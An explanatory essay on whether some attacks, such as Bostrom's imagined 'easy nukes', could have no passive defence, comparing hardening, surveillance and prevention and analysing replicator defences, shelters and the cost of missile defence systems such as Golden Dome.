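# Attacks with no passive defence, and whether only surveillance or prevention could stop them

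## What hardening, monitoring and prevention are

A door lock works against any burglar, and the householder does not need to know who the burglars are, how many there are or what they want. Vaults, vaccines and software patches protect people in much the same way. Some writers on catastrophic risk doubt that this kind of protection will always exist. If somebody invented a weapon that no such protection could stop, at any price, safety would depend on finding the people who might use it or preventing anyone from building it. Both require power over people, which a lock does not. Whether such weapons are possible therefore affects how much surveillance and international control a society should accept.

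### Five ways of stopping harm

Hardening, or passive defence, makes a target able to withstand an attack regardless of who launches it, as a lock does. Active defence detects an attack already under way and stops it, like an alarm that brings a guard while the burglar is still at the window. Deterrence leaves the target as weak as before but discourages people from attacking it, as the threat of prison discourages burglars. Monitoring means observing people, materials or machines to find preparations for an attack, and surveillance is the monitoring of people. For example, a police officer on patrol might notice a man trying one car door after another. Preemption stops an attack before it begins, or blocks the capability for one before anybody can use it, whether by force, law or agreed abstention. Arresting a burglar on the way to the house is preemption, and so is banning the sale of master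 keys.

A preemptive strike answers an attack that is about to come, so whoever orders it needs evidence about a particular opponent's intentions. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), notes that American war plans leaned towards striking the Soviet nuclear arsenal first in any crisis, until both superpowers had forces that could survive a first strike. Prevention acts earlier, when there is no attacker and perhaps no weapon, so it requires a forecast of what people would do with a capability. Bostrom would discourage research into laser enrichment of uranium, for instance, because it could make bomb material easier to produce. Prevention restricts many researchers who never meant any harm.

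Monitoring stops an attack only if somebody acts on the findings. Deterrence fails if the victim cannot identify the attacker, or if the attacker does not fear punishment. The great advantage of hardening is that it requires no knowledge of the attacker.

Both technology and cost limit how far hardening can go. The hardening ceiling is the largest share of attacks of a given class that passive defence could stop with the best attainable technology. The offence–defence balance is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given outlay by an attacker. Shelters might have a high ceiling, stopping nearly every attack of some kind, and still cost more than any country could pay. How high the ceiling needs to be depends on how much damage one successful attack does. If the best possible protection stopped 99 attacks in 100, that would be excellent against burglary. It would be inadequate if a single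 success ruined everything, because the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far most have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful, or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic ...".

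Bostrom calls the present kind of world order the semi-anarchic default condition, and it has three features. First, states have too little capacity for preventive policing to make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has limited capacity for global governance, with no reliable way to solve coordination problems that involve vital national security interests. Third, people and groups have diverse motives. Many pursue money, power or convenience, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even if they had to sacrifice a great deal to do it.

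Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom estimates that 15 per cent is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu as a share of population. He sets the threshold below human extinction because he wants to know how bad an outcome must be to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. He presumes that even people deeply suspicious of government surveillance would want much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions.

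He sorts vulnerabilities into four types, by who causes the damage and why.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Illustration | What could stabilize it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden danger, and well-meaning actors would go ahead with it even if they coordinated perfectly. | A physics experiment that turns the planet into "strange matter" | Neither surveillance nor agreement directly; more caution might help. |
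| 1 | A technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. | Nuclear bombs from everyday materials | Surveillance and interception inside each state, plus agreement where some states refuse to carry it out |
| 2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Enforceable agreement between states |
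| 2b | A great many actors each gain from a slightly damaging act, and the acts add up to devastation. | A much worse version of global warming | Agreement between states, with ordinary enforcement at home in most cases |

In Type 1, a more destructive technology can cross the threshold even if it is harder to make. A small nuclear bomb that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build might leave most cities standing. A pathogen that is equally hard to make but could kill billions from one release would cross the threshold, because only one group would need to succeed.

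Type 1 is also where surveillance matters most. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no threat can deter, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Deterrence would therefore be inadequate even if the police caught every perpetrator. Reducing the number of such people would not help much either, since he estimates that halving it would lower Type 1 risk by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to cause devastation with a future technology, so he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving a number lowers it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty spans four orders, that removes 0.3/4 of the risk, or between 7 and 8 per cent. The remaining option is to watch everybody closely enough to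 intercept anyone who begins to prepare an attack. Bostrom imagines this as a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each citizen wears cameras and microphones.

In both varieties of Type 2, the dangerous actors are ordinary ones responding to incentives. In Type 2a, a government that knew everything about its own citizens could still launch a first strike. Bostrom suspects that better domestic surveillance might make Type 2a worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on governments that could tax, conscript and spread propaganda effectively. Better surveillance might also make arms treaties easier to verify, however. In Type 2b, a private gain of perhaps less than 1 per cent of annual income could tempt half of humanity into an act that ruins everyone. To prevent this, states have to agree on rules, but they can usually punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who slip through.

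### When protection catches up

Bostrom lists four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. Hardening is not among them, but it is part of his account of how long a vulnerability lasts. A vulnerability begins when somebody discovers the dangerous technique and lasts until technology makes it reasonably affordable to keep the damage within acceptable bounds, or until technology regresses so far that nobody can carry out the attack. If no protective technology is possible and no regress occurs, the world is permanently vulnerable. Bostrom suggests that there may be no possible protection against nuclear weapons.

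Permanent vulnerability is the strongest form of the hardening ceiling, in which targets cannot withstand enough of the attacks at any level of technology. Strictly, it claims even more than that, since protective technology would include interceptors as well as walls and filters. The word "affordable" also makes the offence–defence balance relevant, because a vulnerability might stay open for a very long time if protection is possible but costs too much.

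A claim about all future technology is hard to establish, and *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) gives a further reason for care. Nielsen uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, immensely destructive procedures that are nearly impossible to govern. He first thought their existence depended on the laws of physics at a given level of technology. He later found this too simple, because whether a molecule can set off a pandemic depends, among other things, on how well existing immune systems can make antibodies. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the targets, which people can change, and the ceiling marks how far such changes could go.

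If protection is possible but late, the order of inventions matters. Differential technological development is the principle of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. It makes sense even if every possible invention will arrive some day, because a good air filter helps far more if it arrives ten years before a new pathogen than ten years after. Nielsen points out that nobody has worked out how to align the market with this principle. Safety is largely a public good, which markets undersupply, and he would like people to provide it out of self-interest as well as altruism, perhaps through taxes on harmful technologies. Bostrom concedes that the principle gains time but does not solve the problem if destruction still has the advantage at technological maturity, the point at which a civilization can do nearly everything that is feasible.

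Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. Nielsen proposes a rough opposite, the Friendly World Hypothesis, which says it is extremely unlikely that any set of capabilities will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. Many positions lie between the two. Evidence is hard to find, partly because Bostrom's hypothesis sets no date, so no number of years without catastrophe could refute it. Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sands, where fire is essentially unknown. Its inhabitants would have every reason to feel safe until a chemist made a little oxygen and a spark, which would set the sands on fire. Bostrom therefore treats his argument as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, weighted roughly by the probability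 that his hypothesis is true. He doesn't say whether it outweighs the danger of oppression.

### Active shields and relinquishment

Writers on nanotechnology had this argument decades earlier. The engineer Eric Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that tiny self-replicating machines could out-compete bacteria and reduce the biosphere to dust in days, "at least if we make no preparation". He proposed preparing "active shields", defences that respond to a threat as it appears. Bradbury (1999), in a mailing-list post, likened them to a car's airbag. Marlow, in another post, inferred that such a shield is useless unless its weapons are superior to all others, which would make it a formidable thing to control. Bostrom (1997) asked on a mailing list whether anybody had studied whether active shields would be feasible against an enemy with nanotechnology. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun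 Microsystems, proposed prevention instead. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000) he called for relinquishment, meaning that researchers should give up the most dangerous lines of work.

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, tried to put numbers on the threat. Ignoring heat, and with replicators spread evenly over the globe, a machine that copied itself every 100 seconds could consume the biosphere in about two hours. But building a kilogram of such machinery would release roughly 100 megajoules, and the Earth sheds heat by radiation, at a rate that depends on its temperature. The last doubling of the population therefore takes at least

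t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)

where E is the heat released in that doubling, R the Earth's radius, ε its emissivity, σ the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, T the surface temperature and S the absorbed sunlight. If the replicators are to warm the planet by no more than about 4°C, which Freitas put near the threshold for immediate detection, they need about 20 months. Faster replicators run hotter and show up sooner.

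The result depends heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules per kilogram. At 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, which Drexler thought possible in theory, the replicators could complete their last doubling in about 14 hours with the same warming. McCluskey also objected that replicators with no need to hide might get around the heat limit and spread faster than Freitas allowed. A warning also helps only if there is a defence ready to send. For one airborne kind of replicator, Freitas calculated about three and a half hours between a detectable dimming of sunlight and a fully darkened sky.

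He therefore wanted defensive machines in position beforehand, and he calculated how much mass they would need. If a replicator takes time τ to copy itself and a defender takes time d to find and disable one, a defending force with d/τ times the replicators' mass can hold their numbers constant. If disabling is ten times quicker than copying, the defenders need a tenth of the replicators' mass. This favours the defence while the replicators are still multiplying, but once they stop and turn to destruction, preparation is the only advantage that remains fully effective. Freitas recommended an international moratorium on free-foraging replicators in non-biological hardware, infrared monitoring of the Earth's surface by satellite, and a long research programme on countermeasures. His proposals combine prevention, monitoring and active defence, and the satellites would detect hot spots on the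 ground without tracking what each person does.

In a response late in 2000, Joy objected to the shield itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later book, makes the standard case against relinquishment. It argues that attempts to block the research will fail and will mainly slow the defensive work of responsible groups. But if good defences are not attainable, delaying the search for them does little harm, and Joy's case for abstention becomes stronger.

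## Easy nuclear weapons, a thought experiment

Unlike Joy and Drexler, who argued about machines that nobody had built, Bostrom starts from a well-documented event and changes one fact of physics. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford, often considered the father of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Szilard was so annoyed that he went for a walk, during which he thought of the chain reaction on which both reactors and bombs depend. Physicists later found that a bomb also needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom supposes instead that anybody could cause a nuclear explosion by running a battery's current through a piece of metal held between two panes of glass.

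The imagined Szilard wants to keep his discovery secret, but his colleagues will go on publishing unless he tells them why they should stop, and telling them spreads the secret. With Einstein's help he gets President Roosevelt's attention, as he did in reality. The real government responded with the Manhattan Project, but the imagined one bans nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories and cannot say why. Universities close their physics departments, and the expelled students and professors try to guess what the danger is. Some guess right and tell their friends, while spies carry the secret abroad and foreign scientists discover it for themselves.

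People then start to blow up cities. Some are nihilists or extortionists, and others only want to see what happens. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, and the authorities enforce the ban with informants, house raids and executions on the spot. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until society has collapsed so far that nobody can build a bomb. Even then, the survivors would pass on the recipe, and the danger would return once people relearned how to make sheet glass and generators.

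### The remedies Bostrom rejects

Secrecy fails first, because everyone who knows the secret has to keep it. If 500 physicists had each worked out the trick and each had a 1 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3 per cent. A physicist could publish it without being malicious or careless. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets of the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. The article's author, Howard Morland, believed that secrecy was helping the nuclear establishment to carry on as usual. Bostrom also mentions a dispute over whether to publish research on avian flu, and says the dispute may have drawn more attention to the results than quiet publication would have. He acknowledges that this record may be biased, since it would not include secrets that scientists kept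 successfully.

Besides secrecy, real weapons are limited by the gap between knowing about a technique and being able to use it. *Some information is too dangerous to be on the internet* (2025) uses the security specialist Bruce Schneier's term "technique propagation" for what happens when that gap closes. A few experts who can cheat coin-operated telephones are a nuisance, but a program that lets every mobile phone owner call for free is a serious problem. With easy nukes the gap doesn't exist, because one leaked sentence is already as usable as the program.

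Removing the materials works well against weapons that need something rare, but in this scenario the ingredients are in every house before anyone knows they are dangerous. Bostrom thinks a government could ban glass production and seize batteries, at least after a few nuclear explosions had made such measures politically possible, but fragments of glass would remain for a long time and some people would hide their batteries. He considers metal too basic to civilization to eliminate.

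Deterrence would stop some of the bombers in the story, such as extortionists, who presumably want to live to spend the money, but it cannot stop people who accept their own destruction. Changing people's motives is difficult for a similar reason, because if one person anywhere can destroy civilization, the number of willing people has to fall to zero. A few could remain in the easy-nukes story, where devastation might require a willing person in each of several hundred cities. Even so, Bostrom finds it hard to imagine anything short of re-engineering human nature that would shrink the apocalyptic residual enough.

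Bostrom counts ideas, procedures and institutional designs as technology, so general relinquishment would require ending nearly all invention everywhere. He calls this unrealistic and says that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. But he does not object to giving up particular dangerous lines of work.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that Bostrom moves too quickly here. A breakdown may seem hopeless to a driver who knows nothing about engines, but not to a mechanic with a good mental map of the car. Ćirković wants researchers to draw a similar map of possible technologies, showing which inventions lead to which, so that societies can identify the black balls and avoid inventing them. This would help most where a danger lies at the end of a long and visible line of research, and much less with a discovery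 like the imagined Szilard's, which takes one clever idea and some household goods. Ćirković considers the objection that an unpredicted technology may have little connection with existing knowledge, and answers that experts have often been wrong to call a technical task impossible. The map could also be dangerous, because Bostrom warns that risk assessment can increase risk by producing information that helps an attacker, and a map of black balls would be an extreme case.

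The remaining option is surveillance and interception. Bostrom says its success depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are and whether an observer can tell them from innocent behaviour. Preparations for the glass-and-metal bomb would be quick, hard to see and easy to mistake for something innocent, since someone carrying a window pane and a battery may only be planning household repairs. The thought experiment that makes the best case for surveillance therefore also describes a weapon that would be very hard to stop that way, even setting aside the harm surveillance would do to a free society.

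### One success or several hundred

Even if anyone could build a nuclear bomb alone, one person still could not destroy civilization, because he would have to make hundreds of bombs and carry them to hundreds of cities without being caught. Bostrom worries instead that hundreds of people who have never met would each destroy one city. Killing 15 per cent of humanity, his threshold, would take 1,200 bombs if each killed a million people.

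Making the bomb harder to build therefore helps a great deal. Most cities might survive what Bostrom calls "moderately easy nukes", which take five people a year to build. The danger from organizations with money and patience would still rise substantially. His examples are Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, in 1995 and Al-Qaeda in 2001.

In "moderately easy bio-doom", the work that would produce a nuclear bomb instead produces a pathogen that kills billions. Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years. Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought biological as well as nuclear weapons, and he thinks they would probably have used them. If the work is hard enough to stop most groups, most cities are safe from the bomb, but a single group that succeeds in making the pathogen could still kill billions.

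A single failure to defend against the pathogen is enough to cause devastation in Bostrom's sense. A defence against bombs could fail hundreds of times before the damage reached that level, though few people would call such a defence a success.

### How reliable the defences would have to be

Bostrom puts no number on the reliability that a defence would need. The calculation that follows is an illustration and not his, and it borrows only his estimate that one person in a million belongs to an undeterrable residual. If everyone on Earth can attack, that gives 8,000 attackers. Suppose that each of them makes one attempt a year, that hardening stops a share h of the attempts and that monitoring stops a share m. If the two work independently, the number of successful attacks a year is

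8,000 × (1 − h) × (1 − m)

If the limit is one success a century, or 0.01 a year, then (1 − h)(1 − m) can be at most 1.25 in a million. With no hardening, monitoring could miss no more than one attempt in 800,000. If hardening stopped 99 per cent of attempts, monitoring could still miss no more than one in 8,000.

Very good hardening therefore makes the watchers' task a hundred times easier, but they must still meet a standard that no police force has met for any ordinary crime. The calculation also has a third factor, the number of people able to attack. If only 10,000 people have the skill or the equipment, and they are no more murderous than anyone else, the expected number of attackers is 0.01 a year, which meets the limit with no other defence.

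| People able to attack | Expected attackers a year | Share monitoring must stop, with no hardening | Share monitoring must stop, if hardening stops 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 8,000 | 99.999875% | 99.9875% |
| 100 million | 100 | 99.99% | 99% |
| 1 million | 1 | 99% | none |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | none | none |

Restricting access can serve the same purpose as surveillance while affecting thousands of people rather than billions. Bostrom argues that when a dangerous technique first appears, it may need special equipment and training, so for a few years only experts in one kind of laboratory might be able to use it. Closer screening of applicants to those laboratories could then reduce the risk noticeably. American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens already have to assess the suitability of staff with access to them, and such controls have become more important since the anthrax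 attacks of 2001. Bostrom sees two weaknesses in the current rules. A bad actor can look for a country with laxer ones, and the rules focus on samples of organisms when the greater danger increasingly lies in information and technology. He also expects access to widen as the technique gets easier, so he sees screening as a delay that leaves time for other measures. Screening would provide no such delay in the easy-nukes thought experiment, because everyone already owns the ingredients.

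A limit of one success a century is lenient for anything like bio-doom. If attacks succeed at random at that average rate, the chance of at least one success in a hundred years is about 63 per cent. To cut that to roughly 1 per cent, the defences would have to let through a hundredth as many attacks, or the number of people with access would have to fall from 10,000 to 100.

The assumption of independence makes the defences look stronger than they are, because an attacker skilled enough to defeat the hardening is probably also better than average at hiding from the police. Suppose that hardening stops 99 per cent of attempts and monitoring stops 99.9875 per cent, but that everyone who escapes the monitoring can also defeat the hardening. Hardening then adds nothing to monitoring, and the expected number of successes is one a year instead of one a century. Hardening could also make monitoring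 more effective, since a well-protected target may force attackers to buy more equipment, recruit more helpers or make several attempts, all of which give the police more to notice.

The attack rate is not fixed either. Bostrom's one in a million refers to people, and few people would attack every year. If each acted once in fifty years, there would be 160 attempts a year and monitoring alone would have to stop 99.99375 per cent of them, which is only slightly easier. A first success would raise the rate, since Bostrom expects that the idea would then be in everybody's mind.

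Ćirković adds that surveillance might itself create attackers. He names this possibility after Ye Wenjie, an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during the Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade the Earth. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant part of the apocalyptic residual, so creeping surveillance could enlarge the group it was meant to catch. He supports this with the novel and scholarship on totalitarian ideology, but gives no measurements. If better monitoring raised the share of attempts stopped from 50 to 55 per cent, about 11 per cent more attackers would cancel the gain. If it raised the share from 90 to 99 per cent, the number of attackers would have to grow tenfold to do so. Ćirković's objection is therefore more serious for mediocre surveillance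 than for the nearly perfect kind Bostrom has in mind, although a state would presumably have to pass through the first to reach the second.

### How many people would do it

Bostrom judges one in a million to be plausible, but he does not derive the figure from data. A sceptic can point out that people with a purpose, such as a territorial claim, usually want something to remain afterwards, and that those who want destruction for its own sake are few and often not very competent. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Who would destroy the world?* (2016) lists kinds of people who might want mass destruction, including apocalyptic terrorists who think the world must be destroyed to be saved, ecoterrorists who see human extinction as the price of saving the biosphere, and individuals such as school shooters who want to kill as many people as possible before they die. It also includes some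 adherents of negative utilitarianism, the view that ethics is about reducing suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart noticed in 1958 that this view seems to recommend painlessly ending the human race, since nobody would then be left to suffer. The list shows that such people probably exist, but it is little help in estimating how many there are.

Bostrom answers the sceptic with the law of large numbers. Any given person has some small chance of wanting to do such a thing, whether from hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity, so among billions of people a considerable number would want to. As a partial comparison, he cites malicious hackers, who have shut down a city's services for ransom and also seem to act from ideology and curiosity. He concedes that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would write a computer virus.

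The conclusion holds even if Bostrom's estimate of how many people would be willing to attack is far too high. If only one person in a billion were willing and everybody had the means, there would be eight attackers a year, and monitoring without hardening would still have to stop 99.875 per cent of them. The number of willing people would have to be 800,000 times smaller than he supposes for the problem to disappear by itself. For easy nukes, then, whether such a weapon can exist matters more than disagreement about human nature.

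### Whether such weapons are coming

Bostrom's story stipulates the weapon and includes no shelter or shield that would let people stay in the cities. His imagined citizens can flee, and dispersal is a crude kind of hardening, since a bomb kills fewer people where fewer live. The story shows what would follow from a very low hardening ceiling, but it gives no evidence that any real weapon has one.

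The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), doubts the warning, common among people in technology, that guns, germs, hacking and the like are letting ever smaller groups do ever more damage. He says he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. Sandberg's 2018 index of the theoretical deadliness of weapons rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 and nuclear weapons were about equally deadly per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

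*The Search for signals of technological activities in the galaxy* (2010) reports that a coefficient of weapon lethality, the greatest number of people a weapon could kill in an hour, grew by a factor of 60 million in a century. This figure looks more alarming, but it describes the deadliest weapon in existence, which only a state can afford, rather than deadliness per dollar. A reader of Hanson's post made a better objection: a thief does not pay what a weapon cost to build, so low deadliness per dollar protects people only as long as the weapons are not stolen.

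*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) claims that nuclear weapons are becoming easier to build. It says that simulation on powerful computers, precision manufacturing and specialized nuclear engineering, once exclusive to advanced nuclear-armed states, are increasingly accessible, and that large language models may soon replace some of the skilled people a secret weapons programme needs. If so, such a programme would be easier to hide. This is a reason to expect more nuclear programmes, but building a bomb would still be far harder than in the thought experiment, where one person can make one in an afternoon.

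Hanson's point counts heavily against anyone who says that the world is already becoming an easy-nukes world. It counts for less against Bostrom, who makes no such claim and needs only one invention that breaks the trend. No one could have predicted Hiroshima from a chart of the power of explosives up to 1944. Hanson also complains, citing the lawyers' saying that bad cases make bad law, that extreme and unlikely stories can support less government as easily as more, and that nobody has a good method for weighing them against one another. Bostrom partly answers this by claiming only that the hypothesis is one reason among others. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* criticises Bostrom, but in the comments its author accepts that reading of him while still rejecting the narrower claim.

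Maxwell Tabarrok (2022) argues that wide and fast technological progress can lower the risk of drawing a black ball, and that a global surveillance state might increase existential risk. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by contrast, predicts that a burst of invention would raise the yearly risk of global catastrophe, at least for many years, even though technology can also protect people. The two views differ on which inventions would arrive first. Bostrom assumes an answer in his thought experiment, where the bomb arrives in 1933 and no protection is ever invented.

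Nielsen took a Friendly World for granted for most of his life and now doubts it. He thinks people's views on this depend a good deal on their training. Physicists and chemists have repeatedly seen simple rules produce astonishing results, while an economist has less reason to expect a dangerous surprise from nature. His Friendly World Hypothesis concerns the end of civilization, whereas the devastation in Bostrom's hypothesis can stop well short of that, so the two are not quite opposites. A technology that reliably destroyed several hundred cities but left the rest of the world standing would satisfy both. Hardening may therefore not be enough even if Nielsen's hypothesis is true.

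One popular argument for a Friendly World is that if some simple arrangement of common materials could cause a catastrophe, it would have happened by accident long ago. Nielsen replies that only a minute fraction of the possible arrangements have occurred by chance, even over billions of years. New weapons usually come from people who understand the underlying science and so don't have to search at random. Experts can also wrongly dismiss a danger. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, said the atomic bomb would never go off.

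The energy in a nuclear explosion does not make an easy bomb implausible either. A kiloton is a little over 4 trillion joules, and Nielsen calculates that this much electricity would cost roughly $50,000 wholesale. An American B83 bomb costs about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars, including research and testing but not operating costs. Even the design may not be much of an obstacle. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee that he knew a way to make a crude bomb so simple that he did not want to describe it. Nielsen reports that the physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and then carried out the design. Zimmerman would still have needed plutonium to build the bomb.

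## Real nuclear weapons and the control of fissile material

Zimmerman lacked plutonium, and the difficulty of getting it is much of the reason civilization has survived nuclear weapons since 1945 with ordinary policing, without watching everybody. In other respects these weapons are close to what Bostrom fears. No country has found a reliable way to protect its cities from them. States have refrained from nuclear attacks on each other, at least partly for fear of retaliation. Everyone else has failed to obtain enough fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium whose atoms split in the explosion.

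### What shelters can do

A nuclear explosion kills at once by blast, heat and radiation. One near the ground also kills later through fallout, the radioactive dust that drifts downwind. Shelters work well against fallout. As a rule of thumb, its radiation falls to a tenth with every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so it is at about a hundredth of its one-hour level after two days and about a thousandth after two weeks. People who spend those two weeks behind enough earth or concrete, with food and water, have a good chance of surviving. Switzerland has required shelters in new buildings since the 1960s and has shelter places for roughly its whole population.

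Blast is much harder to withstand. The American Physical Society's study *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) warns that one warhead over a major American city could kill a million people and reduce 100 square miles to rubble. Strong shelters would save some of those people, mostly those far from the centre, but an attacker could compensate. The distance at which blast kills grows roughly with the cube root of the weapon's power. If shelters halved this distance, the deadly area would shrink to a quarter, and the attacker could restore it with four warheads or with a single warhead eight times as powerful.

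People also need enough warning to reach a shelter. A missile from North Korea would reach Boston in about 40 minutes, and many people would not get underground in time. After a war with many explosions, soot from burning cities might cool the climate and ruin harvests, and two weeks of stored food would then be little help. A large nuclear war could therefore still be devastating in Bostrom's sense, even if shelters saved a great many lives.

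Hardening has protected the weapons themselves better than it has protected citizens. A missile silo is small enough to bury in thick concrete, and a submarine can hide in the ocean. A government can therefore preserve its ability to strike back even if it cannot protect its citizens.

### The cost of shooting missiles down

In 1983, President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a large-scale active defence that would have attacked missiles at several stages, from launch to re-entry. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, he imagined that it would ultimately make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete".

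In 1985 Paul Nitze, who advised Reagan on arms control, said that a missile defence had to be able to survive a direct attack and had to cost less to expand than the extra missiles needed to overcome it. If stopping one more missile costs more than building one, an opponent with similar resources can always overwhelm the defence by building more. A defence that fails Nitze's test might still be useful against a much poorer enemy.

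Reagan's missile defence programme never produced a system that could pass. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society found that it would take at least a decade of research to learn whether lasers and particle beams could work as missile defences. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush reduced the aim to stopping limited strikes, and the Clinton administration closed the programme in 1993. According to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, technical problems and high costs particularly hampered the weapons planned for orbit.

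The 2025 study by physicists examined whether the United States could stop one intercontinental missile from North Korea, or ten fired in quick succession. This was an easier problem than Reagan's, and it left out the larger and more sophisticated forces of Russia and China. A missile's engines burn for three to five minutes, during which it is bright and easy to find, but an interceptor has to be close by to reach it in time. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes. That leaves more time to intercept it, but in a vacuum a light decoy travels exactly like a heavy warhead, and the study describes the problem of such countermeasures as unsolved. The final descent through the atmosphere lasts less than a minute, so interceptors would have to be very near whatever they protect.

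Placing interceptors in orbit would get them close to the launch site. But satellites at low altitude cannot stay over one spot, so nearly all of them are somewhere else when a missile rises. An interceptor can reach a liquid-fuelled missile only if it is within roughly 1,000 kilometres. The American Physical Society estimates that the United States would need about this many:

| North Korean attack | Interceptors needed, if they fire almost automatically | Interceptors needed, with 30 seconds to decide |
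|---|---|---|
| 1 liquid-fuelled missile | 400 | 500 |
| 4 liquid-fuelled missiles | 1,600 | 2,200 |
| 10 liquid-fuelled missiles | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| 1 solid-fuelled missile | 1,600 | 3,600 |
| 10 solid-fuelled missiles | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Solid-fuelled missiles are much harder to stop because their engines burn for only about 170 seconds, compared with 289 for liquid-fuelled ones. An attacker also gains by firing all its missiles at once, because other satellites take about 200 seconds to move into the gap left by interceptors that have fired. All these numbers are optimistic, because they hold only if every interceptor works, North Korea uses no countermeasures, and the system is not used to protect Alaska or northern cities elsewhere in the United States.

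The system of 5,500 interceptors would cost $100 billion to $180 billion to set up, or $10 billion to $18 billion for each missile in the salvo. North Korea could add a missile for about $20 million. The physicists conclude that the defender would have to spend about 1,000 times as much as the attacker. They accept that cheaper rockets and satellites could lower the defender's costs tenfold or more, but a ratio of 100 to 1 would still fail Nitze's test badly.

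Israel's Iron Dome reportedly stops 80 to 90 per cent of the short-range rockets it engages. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* does not accept this record as evidence for a shield against intercontinental missiles. Even if such a shield could match that success rate, it would not be enough. A system with a 90 per cent chance of stopping each warhead would stop all ten warheads in a group only 35 per cent of the time (0.9¹⁰). If Russia launched 1,500 warheads, roughly the number it deploys on long-range forces, about 150 would get through.

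### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence, now called Golden Dome, against missile attacks of every kind, including those by Russia and China. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that a system broadly matching the order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, with interceptors in orbit accounting for 60 per cent of this. According to TWZ, the design has 7,800 of these interceptors and could engage ten missiles at once with two shots at each. Air drag would bring each interceptor down after about five years, so keeping 7,800 in orbit for 20 years would take about 30,000.

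At $22 million a satellite, the first set would cost about $17 billion for each of the ten missiles, close to the physicists' figure. Cheap rockets would hardly change this, because at $500 a kilogram, less than today's typical price, launches make up under 5 per cent of the cost. CBO also judged that Russia or China could overwhelm the whole system with the forces they already have.

The Pentagon's estimate is much lower, at $185 billion, but it covers a different design. David Mosher of CBO told senators in September 2026 that his office had not estimated the cost of the Pentagon's own design, as MeriTalk's *Sen King* reports. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute has projected costs from $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, depending mainly on the interceptors in orbit, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

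General Michael Guetlein, who runs Golden Dome, described more modest goals in September 2026. By 2028 the Pentagon would connect existing systems to defend against a limited attack by a rogue state or a surprise strike on American leaders, and by 2035 it would add newer technology. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) adds that twelve contractors have passed ground tests of parts for the orbital interceptors, and that flight tests will begin in 2027. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests of Golden Dome itself checked software and the links between sensors and weapons.

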